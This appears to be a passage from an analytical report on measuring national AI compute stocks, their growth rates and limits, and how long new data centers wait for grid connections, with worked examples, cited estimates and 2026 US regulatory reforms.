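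Chips do change hands quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 280,000 H100e that xAI had built for its own models. The R&D share of OpenAI's compute fell from nearly three quarters to about half in one year, which also suggests that developers can adjust the split between R&D and serving, although OpenAI may have assigned new chips to serving instead of moving old ones. However, a company that takes chips away from paying customers loses revenue. A government that counts a commercial data center as training compute should ask who would pay for the interruption.

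Developers can also train a model across several sites. IFP reports that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model on 55,000 TPUs in several data centers. In late 2024 Google was reportedly upgrading the fiber links at a campus in Nebraska and three others nearby, which would let it train on all four together.

How much a second site speeds up training depends on the link between the sites. Suppose two equal sites train a model with a trillion parameters. In each step, both sites compute for 20 seconds and then exchange 2 terabytes of corrections. The exchange takes 0.16 seconds over a link that carries 100 terabits per second, which barely slows training. Over a link of 1 terabit per second, it takes 16 seconds, so each step lasts 36 seconds instead of 20. The two sites together then do only 11 percent more work than one site alone in the same time. Developers can have the sites exchange corrections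 less often, but this changes the training method and may produce a worse model.

Google also owned the chips, the buildings and the network, an advantage that a ministry would lack. A country's data centers usually belong to several companies that use different chips and have no reason to connect their data centers.

Newer training methods are the strongest reason to count scattered chips. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, which separate groups of chips can do with little contact as long as they regularly receive the updated model. Denain and Wu describe reinforcement learning as "inference-heavy" and assume a utilization of only 5 to 20 percent, or 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. At 10 percent, the 100,000 H100e cluster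 would deliver 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so this kind of training needs many more chips for the same number of operations.

Research is also starting to use compute the way serving does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Those agents run on inference chips, and Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' spending on them has recently been doubling about every month.

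The evidence favors counting the whole stock as capacity for AI development, since final training runs use such a small part of it. But the total doesn't show whether a country could train a large model from scratch. To judge that, a ministry needs to know the size of each linked cluster and the share of it that a developer could get.

In the imaginary country with several totals, domestic customers use 95,000 H100e, which the formula converts to 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. No single run could reach that, because the chips are split between two campuses, a state supercomputer and sites abroad. The largest part is the 40,000 H100e that domestic customers rent on the American company's campus. A developer that could rent all 40,000 as a single linked block could train a model with 10²⁶ operations. The state supercomputer, with 10,000 H100e, could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly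 more than GPT-4's training needed, but only if no other researchers used it for the three months.

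## How fast the stock is growing

Published growth rates for AI compute range from about 2 to 5 times per year, mainly because they measure different things: the world's total stock, the chips added each year, the largest single data center, one developer's chips, or the operations used for one model. Over four years, growth of 2.3 times per year multiplies a quantity by 28, while growth of 5 times per year multiplies it by 625. A planner who applies the wrong rate to a country's stock can therefore be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

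### Growth factors and doubling times

Some sources give a yearly growth factor and others a doubling time. The conversion uses natural logarithms (ln):

Doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln (yearly growth factor)

Growth of 3.3 times per year means a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.194 = 7.0 months. The table lists Epoch AI's latest estimate for each rate.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period | Doubling time |
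|---|---|---|---|
| The world's total stock | 3 times | 2025 | 8 months |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 2024 to mid-2026 | 9 months |
| Compute of the largest data center | 3.3 times | August 2024 to May 2026 | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest data center | 2.3 times | August 2024 to June 2026 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's compute | 4 times | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | 6 months |
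| Operations used to train one frontier model | 5 times | Since 2020 | 5 months |

### The stock and the yearly additions

If nobody retires any chips, the stock and the additions are related by:

Growth of the stock = 1 + (chips added during the year ÷ stock at the start)

The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and additions were 2.7 times as large as in 2024. The stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so it must have been about 7 million at the start of the year and grown by about 13 million. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times as large as in 2025, they will be about 33 million H100e, and the stock will grow by a factor of about 2.7 (1 + 33 ÷ 20). That is consistent with the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

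A single country's stock of compute can grow at a very different rate from its annual additions. If a country starts with 100,000 H100e and buys 50,000 every year, its additions don't grow, but its stock grows by 50 percent in the first year and 33 percent in the second.

Epoch AI's headlines make it easy to confuse growth in the stock of computing capacity with growth in additions to it. In January 2026 it announced that "global AI computing capacity" was doubling every 7 months. In October it announced that "new global AI computing capacity" was doubling every 9 months. Epoch AI fitted both trends to quarterly sales, although the January headline seems to describe the stock. The stock and its additions grow at the same rate only after growth has been steady for some time.

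The two figures differ because they cover different periods. The January trend starts in 2022 and gives growth of 3.3 times per year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It includes 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia's H100 went on sale. The October trend starts in 2024, after that surge, which makes it a better guide to the near future. Epoch AI also sees signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

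### One site, one developer, one model

The record for the largest data center by computing power rose from about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI fitted its trend of 3.3 times per year to only ten record-setting events. When it randomly varied the capacities and dates to reflect the uncertainty in them, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times per year.

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's because the developer can rent a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years, as Epoch AI notes, so this rate may not be typical.

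The best public evidence of growth in 2026 is spending on compute. Epoch AI's November figures show Anthropic's spending growing by a factor of 4 per year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3. Spending is an imperfect measure because rental prices change. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30 percent in 2026. At that higher price, three times the money buys only 2.3 times as many hours.

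No developer can increase its compute faster than the whole industry for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together use 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's stock triples. After five years, they would use more than 80 percent of the world's compute. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate, unless they could make the whole industry grow faster.

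Training operations per model have grown fastest, by about 5 times per year since 2020 (90 percent interval of 4 to 6), according to Epoch AI. Part of this growth came from longer training runs, so the figure overstates how quickly developers acquired chips. It is also the least current rate in the table, because Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

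### Splitting growth into power and efficiency

A grid planner needs to know how much of the growth in computing power requires more electricity. The split is:

Growth in compute = growth in power × growth in compute per watt

Compute at the largest data centers grew by a factor of 3.3 per year and IT power by a factor of 2.3, so compute per watt rose by about 40 percent per year (3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate of improvement for AI hardware in general.

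The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI infers most sites' compute from their power and likely chips, which builds the hardware trend into the result. The two growth rates are also too uncertain to determine the ratio on their own. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for power growth is 1.9 to 2.7 times per year, and the interval for compute growth is wider. The figure of 1.4 is credible mainly because manufacturers publish the speed and power of each chip.

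*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5 times per year from 2019 to 2025, because developers used 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. If speed per chip rises 1.6 times each year and speed per watt rises 1.4 times, each new chip draws about 14 percent more power than the previous year's. A ministry that forecasts electricity demand by counting chips has to allow for this increase.

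The site figures give the record for a single data center, not the national total. In a country with ten data centers of 100,000 H100e each, doubling the size of one would double the record but raise the total by only 10 percent. The records for power and compute can also belong to different sites. In November 2026, New Carlisle in Indiana had the most IT power, with 1,037 MW compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had more compute because its chips are more efficient.

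### Better coverage can look like growth

Suppose a country has 1 million H100e and nobody installs any more. In the first year the ministry's list covers 30 percent of the stock, or 300,000 H100e. A year later, after a more thorough search, it covers 45 percent, or 450,000. The list has grown by 50 percent and the country's computing power has not grown at all. In general:

Measured growth = true growth × (coverage now ÷ coverage before)

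If the stock had really doubled, the list would have tripled.

Epoch AI's database of data centers covered about 15 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025 and 44 percent in September 2026. This wider coverage alone would have almost tripled the compute listed in the database.

A ministry can avoid most of this error by recording when each newly discovered site opened and correcting the totals for earlier years. Epoch AI's database allows such corrections because it has dated milestones for every site. Poor coverage has less effect on the record sizes for single sites because the researchers look for the largest data centers first, although they may have missed one outside the United States.

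Errors that stay the same from year to year have little effect on the measured growth rate. If a ministry overestimates its stock by 20 percent every year, the growth rate is still right. But if each year's total can independently be 20 percent too high or too low, a true doubling could be measured as anything from a 1.3-fold to a 3-fold increase.

### Announced sites, small stocks and revisions

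Counting announced chips can inflate a growth rate even more than coverage can. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips in publicly known projects. On July 1, 2026, it listed about 100,000 chips in operation, 309,000 that companies were installing and 1.66 million that they had only announced. The total is about 20 times the number in operation.

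The world's true ratio of announced to working chips is probably much lower than the index's. Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips of all kinds by October 2025, so the index must miss most of the chips in use. Companies publicize their plans more readily than their installed hardware, so any national list compiled from press releases will probably overrepresent planned chips.

Construction figures are a better guide than announcements to what will open soon. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) reports both. According to the research firm Wood Mackenzie, companies added 49 GW of planned projects in the United States in the third quarter of 2025 and 25 GW in the fourth. Those announcements alone would have suggested a construction boom, but capacity under construction in North America's main data center markets fell from 6.4 GW to 6 GW over the year, according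 to the real estate firm CBRE. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, since CBRE's count leaves out smaller markets where companies may be building large AI campuses.

Growth rates also mean little when the starting stock is small, and the number of H100e added is then more informative. Epoch AI estimates that a campus in Sines, Portugal, had 32,000 H100e in April 2026 and will have 470,000 by September 2027. If Portugal had no other AI chips, its stock would grow about sixfold per year, twice as fast as the world's did in 2025, but the country would still have less than a third of the compute Colossus 2 had in November 2026. A whole continent's stock can also be small. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote in June that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seemed to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

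The latest figures are the most likely to change. When Epoch AI estimated the power of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, some fourth-quarter sales figures were not yet available, so it assumed that Nvidia, Google and AMD had kept growing at their average rate since early 2024. This is a sensible way to estimate the total, but it means the last data point can't show whether growth has slowed.

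Correcting one company's figures can greatly change a national growth rate. For example, the ministry of a country with only Amazon chips might use a correct figure one year and an estimate 1.8 times the true figure the next, like Epoch AI's estimate of January 2026. The country's stock would then appear to have grown by a factor of 2.5, when the true factor was 1.4.

Forecasts for individual sites change too. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to become the one with the most computing power in November 2027. The site is not on Epoch AI's September list of future record holders by electrical power, though a site with that much computing power probably would be.

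### Limits in money, chips and power

Growth of 2.5 times per year would multiply yearly additions by almost 100 between 2025 and 2030. Whether that is possible depends on how much companies can spend, how many chips factories can make and how much electricity is available.

Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion per year, or almost 1 percent of the world's output, according to Epoch AI. A dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power each year. For annual additions of computing power to keep growing 2.5 times per year, spending would have to grow about 1.9 times per year (2.5 ÷ 1.3). At that rate, it would reach about $14 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of today's world output.

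The hyperscalers have been raising their spending by about 70 percent per year. If each dollar also buys 30 percent more compute every year, additions would grow 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2 times per year. This estimate may be somewhat low, because additions grew 2.7 times in 2025, when spending also rose by about 70 percent. But even growth of 70 percent per year would bring spending to about $8 trillion in 2030. For the whole industry to grow 4 times per year, as OpenAI has, spending would have to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

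Money may not be limiting growth today. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the five largest cloud companies would soon invest more than their operations bring in and have to borrow or use their savings. But in August, after studying Anthropic's expansion, it judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Investors may also slow growth by waiting for results. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that they will prefer to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before paying for the next step. Larger projects take longer, so the steps take longer too. A tenfold step every 18 months means growth of 4.6 times per year, while one every 30 months means only 2.5 times. The argument is about the compute used for one model. It is weaker for the total stock, because many companies build at once without waiting for one another.

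The most detailed long-range estimate of chip production comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. The forecast assumes that about 700 extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips, will exist by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026 onward, they could produce enough chips to draw 780 to 870 GW.

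AI data centers had about 30 GW of power capacity at the start of 2026, and probably added roughly 16 GW of that in 2025. If the power needed by new chips keeps growing 1.8 times per year, the world will add more than 600 GW by the end of 2030. That would require more than 70 percent of the chipmaking machines' output through 2031, leaving too little for phones, ordinary computers and everything else that needs advanced chips. Memory and chip packaging could run short even sooner. The current growth rate is therefore unlikely to last until 2030, although manufacturers might get more out of each machine than the forecast assumes.

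Electricity may limit individual sites before it limits the total, partly because of the wait for grid connections. The sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. A line fitted through the planned records grows by a factor of only 1.5 per year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, since there are only five planned records and companies may still change their plans.

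### Forecasts and how they have done

In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion if past trends continued. On that trend, the leading system would grow from about 300 MW in early 2025 to roughly 0.9 to 1 GW by November 2026. New Carlisle, with 1.04 GW of IT power, is slightly ahead of this projection.

Epoch AI's trend for the largest site by computing power has also been fairly accurate so far. Fitted to data through May 2026, it reaches about 1.4 million H100e in late November, and Epoch AI later estimated Colossus 2 at 1,475,000. But six months is a short test, and Epoch AI does not expect another site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

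AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast*, written in April 2025 for the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted that the world's stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 per year. It assumed that each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and production would grow by a factor of 1.65. Starting from 10 million H100e, the forecast gives about 18 to 23 million at the end of 2025, depending on whether the starting figure was for April 2025 or the end of 2024. That is close to the 20 million that Epoch AI later estimated.

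The forecast was right partly because two errors canceled out. Epoch AI's figures put the stock nearer 7 million H100e at the end of 2024, and it then tripled. The forecast also put the stock at 100 million by the end of 2027, which will be too low unless growth slows soon. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will be closer to 140 million.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' investment has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, as Epoch AI had projected.

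The longer forecasts differ mainly in how soon growth slows. AI Futures Project predicted 435 GW of AI compute in 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, because it assumes that a shortage of EUV machines will reduce yearly growth from about 2.2 times now to 1.25 times. To go from 30 GW to 370 GW in five years, electrical power would have to grow by an average of about 1.65 times per year, or computing power by 2.3 times if efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent per year. Reaching 370 GW would still require about 40 percent of what EUV machines could produce.

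Europe 2031 also forecasts that Europe's AI data centers will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031, a growth factor of about 1.6 per year. This forecast is less reliable than the world forecast because it assumes that companies and governments will complete most of the projects they have announced. If they built only half of the additional capacity, Europe would have about 11 GW in 2031, a growth factor of 1.4 per year. But the forecasters point out that some projects for 2031 may not be public yet, which would make their total too low.

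## How long a new data center waits for a grid connection

In 2022, a developer who asked an American utility to connect a data center typically waited 12 to 18 months for power. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports a figure from the real estate company JLL that puts the national average at four years now. Other published figures for the United States run from 90 days to seven years. Much of this spread arises because people time different parts of the process, and some figures describe power plants rather than data centers.

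### Where the clock starts and stops

The interconnection lead time runs from the request for a grid connection to energization, the date on which the site first receives power through it. An imaginary 200 MW data center might pass these milestones:

| Milestone | Months after the request |
|---|---|
| Developer requests a connection | 0 |
| Utility finishes its studies | 14 |
| Both sides sign the connection agreement | 18 |
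| Developer announces the project and starts building | 20 |
| Energization, with the first 50 MW | 48 |
| First chips run | 50 |
| Full load of 200 MW | 62 |

For this project, a grid operator that publishes study times would report 14 months, while a researcher who counts from the announcement to the first running chips would report 30. The interconnection lead time is 48 months, and the developer waits 62 months for all the power it requested.

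The industry's usual phrase, "time to power", can refer to more than one of these periods. Lovely defines it as the time from the first request until the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts, which would be about 62 months here. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), uses it for the time from the announcement or the start of construction to first operation, which was 30 months for the same project.

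Published figures for a single site can differ. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that OpenAI energized the first phase of Stargate Abilene in 13 months, but they also cite an estimate that the phase was operating about 16 months after construction began. They report that the company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to start operating a 100 MW data center there, while their appendix gives about three and a half years for a Colt project in the same city. If both Colt figures refer to the same campus, they probably differ mostly because they count from different starting dates.

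The date of the request can also be unclear. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that many utilities treat an informal inquiry as a formal application. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published the report in May 2026, although the text dates from September 2025. A ministry comparing utilities should check that they all measure the wait from the same kind of document.

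### What happens between the request and full load

According to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a full connection process has seven phases, but only a minority of American utilities and grid operators have all seven. The process begins with informal talks and a formal application, in which the developer states the site's location, its peak demand and how quickly that demand will grow. The utility then does a quick screening for nearby power lines and obvious obstacles.

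Engineers then carry out a system impact study, simulating the grid with the new load attached to look for overloaded lines, voltage problems and instability. They list the upgrades that would fix these problems, then turn that list into designs for the substation and its protective equipment in a facilities study. In a presentation, ESIG, the industry group that published Thomas and Matevosyan's report, puts the study stage at 3 to 12 months for utilities that own power plants and work outside a regional grid operator's area. The range is 6 to 18 months for cooperatives and 6 to 24 months for utilities inside such an area, which have to coordinate with the operator.

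Grid connection studies have become harder because utilities designed most of their procedures for loads under 50 to 100 MW. In July 2024, after an ordinary fault on the grid in northern Virginia, 60 data centers switched to backup power at almost the same time, and the grid lost more than 1,500 MW of demand. Power plants were then producing more electricity than customers were using, which can cause outages. Engineers now want detailed models of how a data center's equipment will react to a fault, but developers often keep those details secret, according to Powell and colleagues.

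Many utilities also study requests one at a time. When a developer withdraws after its study, the utility may have to redo the analysis for projects further back in the queue. Powell and colleagues recommend cluster studies, which examine a group of requests together. ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, was finalizing a version of this in mid-2026.

After the studies, the utility and the developer sign an agreement on costs, responsibilities and the schedule. Getting equipment and building transmission lines comes next and is usually the slowest part. Large power transformers take two to four years to arrive from most manufacturers, according to Lovely. Powell and colleagues say that transmission projects typically take five to ten years, while designing and building a data center takes only six to twelve months. The data center figure seems low for a large AI site, since Lovely gives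 18 to 24 months for the building's shell alone, and Thomas and Matevosyan give two to three years for a new data center. Even with these longer estimates, the building will often be ready long before a new transmission line.

Because the utility can order equipment and build at the same time, only the slowest task matters:

Lead time = studies + agreement + the longest of (transformer delivery, substation work, transmission line)

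In the imaginary project, the studies took 14 months, the agreement took 4 months, and the slowest item, a transformer, took 30 months, for a total of 48 months. If the site had also needed a transmission line that took seven years from the signing of the agreement, the lead time would have been 102 months, or eight and a half years. Two sites with the same utility can therefore have very different waits, depending on whether the existing lines have spare capacity. A utility can shorten the wait by ordering transformers before it has a signed agreement, but it may be left with equipment that nobody pays for.

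A data center may not get its full power when it is first energized. Thomas and Matevosyan note that an approved load may wait years for upgrades before it can draw its full power. In the imaginary project, the first 50 MW arrived after 48 months and the other 150 MW after 62, for an average wait of 58.5 months per megawatt. A ministry that records only the energization date would count the full 200 MW as available 14 months too early.

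### Power plants have their own queue

Discussions of data centers often include figures for connecting power plants to the grid, but the two processes involve different checks. For a power plant, engineers mainly check whether the grid can carry its output to customers, while for a data center they check whether the grid can supply the site reliably and cope with sudden changes in its demand.

American power plants go through a fairly standard process, with a formal queue, to connect to the grid. Utilities have mostly handled large loads, such as data centers, case by case, with no common queue. PJM (2026), which operates the country's largest grid, states that it has no queue for loads and relies on its member utilities to report them. A waiting time cited from "the PJM queue" is therefore almost certainly for power plants.

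Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the Texas grid connects projects in two to three years, compared with five to seven years elsewhere in the United States. These figures are for generators, which Texas allows to connect before all the transmission upgrades are complete. It then limits their output when lines are overloaded, an approach known as "connect and manage". Because the figures appear in a list of ways to speed up data centers, a reader could easily mistake them for the time a data center in Texas waits for power.

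Lovely's article on data centers also mentions that more than 2,060 GW of power plants and storage was seeking a grid connection at the end of 2025. Data centers wait in a separate queue, so the wait for power plants and storage is not an estimate of the wait for data centers. The two queues do affect each other, since a region that is short of electricity may be unable to serve a new data center until more power plants connect.

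### Waits by place

The published figures measure the wait in so many different ways that each makes sense only with a description of what it covers. All date from June to August 2026.

| Place | Quoted wait | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 7 years | A 100 MW connection; start and end not stated |
| United States | 4 years | Request to delivery of the contracted power |
| United States, grid power | 30 months | Announcement or construction start to first operation |
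| Texas | 2–3 years | Connection of power plants |
| Scotland | About 3 years | Grid connection |
| Rest of Britain | 5 years or more in places | Grid connection |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | Announcement or construction start to first operation, grid and on-site power combined |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | Same as the United Kingdom, before the war with Iran |
| Germany | 42 months | Same as the United Kingdom |

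The seven-year figure for Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, has the weakest support. Lovely calls it the average wait for a 100 MW connection but names no source. The same passage cites planning documents from Dominion Energy, the local utility, but only for the share of the state's electricity that data centers use. The figure is also unlikely to be an average of recent connections. A site that received power in 2026 after seven years would have applied in 2019, yet the typical American wait in 2022 was still 12 to 18 months. Seven years is more likely to be a forecast for new requests or the longest wait in a congested area. A seven-year forecast is plausible, since Powell and colleagues report that upgrades and connections may now take five to seven years or more. A ministry should still check the figure with the utility before using it.

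For Texas, the evidence about actual data centers comes from individual sites. Stargate Abilene took only 13 months, but OpenAI obtained its first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying, so that time may be weak evidence of how long a grid connection takes in Texas.

In Britain, the overall estimate of 34 months is shorter than the grid wait in much of the country, because it starts later, at the announcement, and includes projects that generate their own power. The British government hopes that its AI Growth Zones, areas with faster approvals, will bring grid connections forward by up to five years. France has identified four sites near power stations where it promises an almost immediate connection.

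The estimate for the Emirates predates the war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider a short war that delays construction by six months and a long one that delays it by a year. Those delays would raise the estimate to 28 or 34 months, both longer than the American average of 24.

### How the Carnegie estimates were made

The American average of 24 months comes from a list of 23 large data centers compiled by Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues left out three sites with no starting date and sorted the other 20 by their main source of power. Grid-powered projects took an average of 25 months from start to first operating phase, and projects with on-site power took 13, though some of the dates used were still only planned.

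The researchers then raised both figures by five months, to 30 and 18, because they thought the list might favor unusually fast projects and expected growing demand to slow future ones. They also considered what people in the industry had said about timelines. The headline figure of 24 months is the average of 30 and 18, so it is not an estimate of the wait for a grid connection. Even the 30-month figure leaves out the time before the announcement, which developers usually make only once they have a permit.

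JLL's four-year average is 18 months longer than the 30-month estimate. Both figures could be right if developers typically announce a project a year or more after asking for power. But the figures cover different projects, so the gap between them doesn't measure how long developers wait to announce.

Estimates for other countries rest on less evidence. The researchers estimated 39 months for grid-powered projects in India, based mainly on two Colt data centers. They have moderate to high confidence in their American figures and moderate to low confidence in the rest, although they consider the order of the countries meaningful. That is reasonable for the United States and Germany, which are 18 months apart, but the two-month gap between the United States and the Emirates is too small to show which was faster, even before the war.

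The study covers ten countries, but not Ireland, the Netherlands or China. Adding a country requires access to its grid companies' records, because satellite images can show when a building opened, as at Huawei's site in Horinger, but not when its owner asked for a connection.

### Why completed projects give the wrong answer

Averaging the waits of only the data centers that have received power gives too low a figure because it leaves out those still waiting.

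Suppose a utility received ten requests five years ago. Three sites received power, after two, three and four years. Two developers withdrew after one year. The other five are still waiting. The average for the completed projects is:

(2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3 years

A developer who hears "three years" will be badly misled, because half of the ten applicants have already waited five years without getting power.

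A better method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times when some patients leave a study early or are still alive at its end. Here, "survival" means still waiting for power. Each time a site connects, the method multiplies the previous share still waiting by the fraction of the remaining applicants who did not connect:

| Years after request | Requests still active | Connected | Estimated share still waiting |
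|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 75% × 5/6 = 62.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 62.5% |

The median wait is the time by which half of the applicants have power. An estimated 62.5 percent are still waiting after five years, so the median is longer than that, but the data are insufficient to estimate how much longer.

The two withdrawn requests count until they leave and then drop out of the calculation. This assumes that, had they stayed, they would have had the same chance of getting power in each later year as the remaining requests. The assumption is doubtful for data centers. Powell and colleagues describe developers who apply in several areas to find out where they can build soonest, and report that projects in the western United States have failed because of long waits. If developers mainly abandon the slowest connections, the true median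 wait is longer than the estimate.

The median wait is clearly above five years unless both withdrawn projects would have connected fairly quickly. If neither would have connected within five years, 70 percent of the ten requests would still be waiting. If both would have connected by the fourth year, exactly half would have power, and the median would no longer be clearly above five years.

Three of the ten requests, or 30 percent, led to a powered site within five years. A grid planner should use this figure to forecast demand, because withdrawn projects will not draw any power. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 37.5 percent applies to a developer who never withdraws.

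Average waits for completed projects are especially misleading when requests have surged recently. A utility that started keeping records three years ago cannot have recorded a completed wait longer than three years, however slow its connections are. The Kaplan–Meier method can combine requests from different years because it counts each one only for as long as the utility has observed it. The ministry needs the date of every request and the date it was connected or withdrawn.

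### Starting sooner with on-site power

A developer can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity at the data center, usually with gas turbines or engines. In the United States this saves about a year, according to the Carnegie estimates of 18 months for on-site power and 30 months for a grid connection. The power source may not account for the whole difference, because the companies in the greatest hurry are probably the most likely to buy turbines. The sample also includes xAI's first Colossus data center, which ran turbines before it had formal air permits.

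On-site power can be worth a higher price if it avoids a delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over its life, while doubling the price of its electricity would cost $441 million. They cite an analysis by the research firm Cleanview that found about 30 percent of planned American data centers are expected to use on-site power.

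Developers that build their own power plants face other bottlenecks: turbines are in short supply, fuel cells often arrive faster but cost more, and solar panels need a lot of land and batteries. According to Powell and colleagues, nearly all data centers with on-site power still need a grid connection, partly because they may need grid power if their generator fails. A data center that starts on turbines in month 30 and connects to the grid in month 48 has an interconnection lead time of 48 months, although its chips have already run for 18 months. A ministry that wants to know when computing power becomes available should record both dates.

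In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, simplified grid studies for on-site power plants by ordering PJM to study only the electricity a plant intends to send to the grid. In an example from Mondaq, a legal news site, a 1,000 MW plant supplies 900 MW to a data center next door, so PJM would need to study only the other 100 MW. FERC later accepted a 50 MW threshold in PJM's rules on subtracting on-site generation from a customer's demand, according to the National Law Review. The old rules let customers reduce their transmission charges by subtracting an unlimited amount, so this change affects the cost of on-site power more than how soon it can be connected.

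### Starting sooner by accepting interruptions

Utilities usually plan for a data center to draw its maximum power at all times, even during the few hours when demand on the grid peaks. Under an interruptible connection, the customer agrees to cut its demand when the grid is under stress, so the utility can connect the data center before finishing upgrades that only those peak hours require.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate 110 GW of new data centers if the centers reduced their grid demand 1 percent of the time. That is more than three times the power capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the start of 2026.

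One percent of a year is about 88 hours. Even if a data center shut down completely for those hours every year, it would lose only about 44 days of operation over twelve years, much less than it would gain by starting a year earlier. The calculation suits training, which a developer can pause and resume. A company that serves customers can't go offline for hours, though it could use batteries or move some of the work to another region.

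Powell and colleagues write that the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, lets large loads connect within 90 days if they accept power cuts during emergencies. The 90 days probably cover only the study, because *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 90-day study for power plants that serve large loads under SPP's related rules. A data center that needs a new substation would still have to wait for it to be built.

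Interruptible service is also not yet widely available. *Beyond the Bottleneck* (2026), a summary of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's review of more than 40 ways to speed up connections, lists interruptible transmission service among the longer-term options because grid planners still have to work out methods for it.

### The US federal reforms of 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC gave the six regional grid operators under its authority 60 days to justify their rules for connecting large loads or propose new ones. ERCOT is not one of the six, so FERC's orders do not cover most of Texas. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. Texas uses a threshold of 75 MW, so a 60 MW data center could be included in one region's large-load figures but not in another's.

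According to FERC's announcement, the operators had to address five subjects: faster studies, fair and transparent cost allocation, on-site generation, new services for flexible loads, and a process for studying power plants that serve nearby data centers. Each operator also had 30 days to explain how it would ensure enough generation. The orders did not themselves change any connection rules, according to a law firm's summary, Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. But FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

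On October 9, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have let it cut power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The rejected parts included an interim service for large loads and rules for customers who bring their own new generating capacity. The decision shows that an operator can't always offer an interruptible connection on its own terms, even when the regulator wants faster connections.

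On November 16, PJM filed a new proposal, called Fast Energization, to study data centers and power plants together and cut the projected study time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Developers would have to show earlier that their projects are ready and that they have the money. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that the other operators' filings focused on flexible loads, customers' own generation and transparent costs. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five filings on November 19. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, later counted all six, with the last filed that same day.

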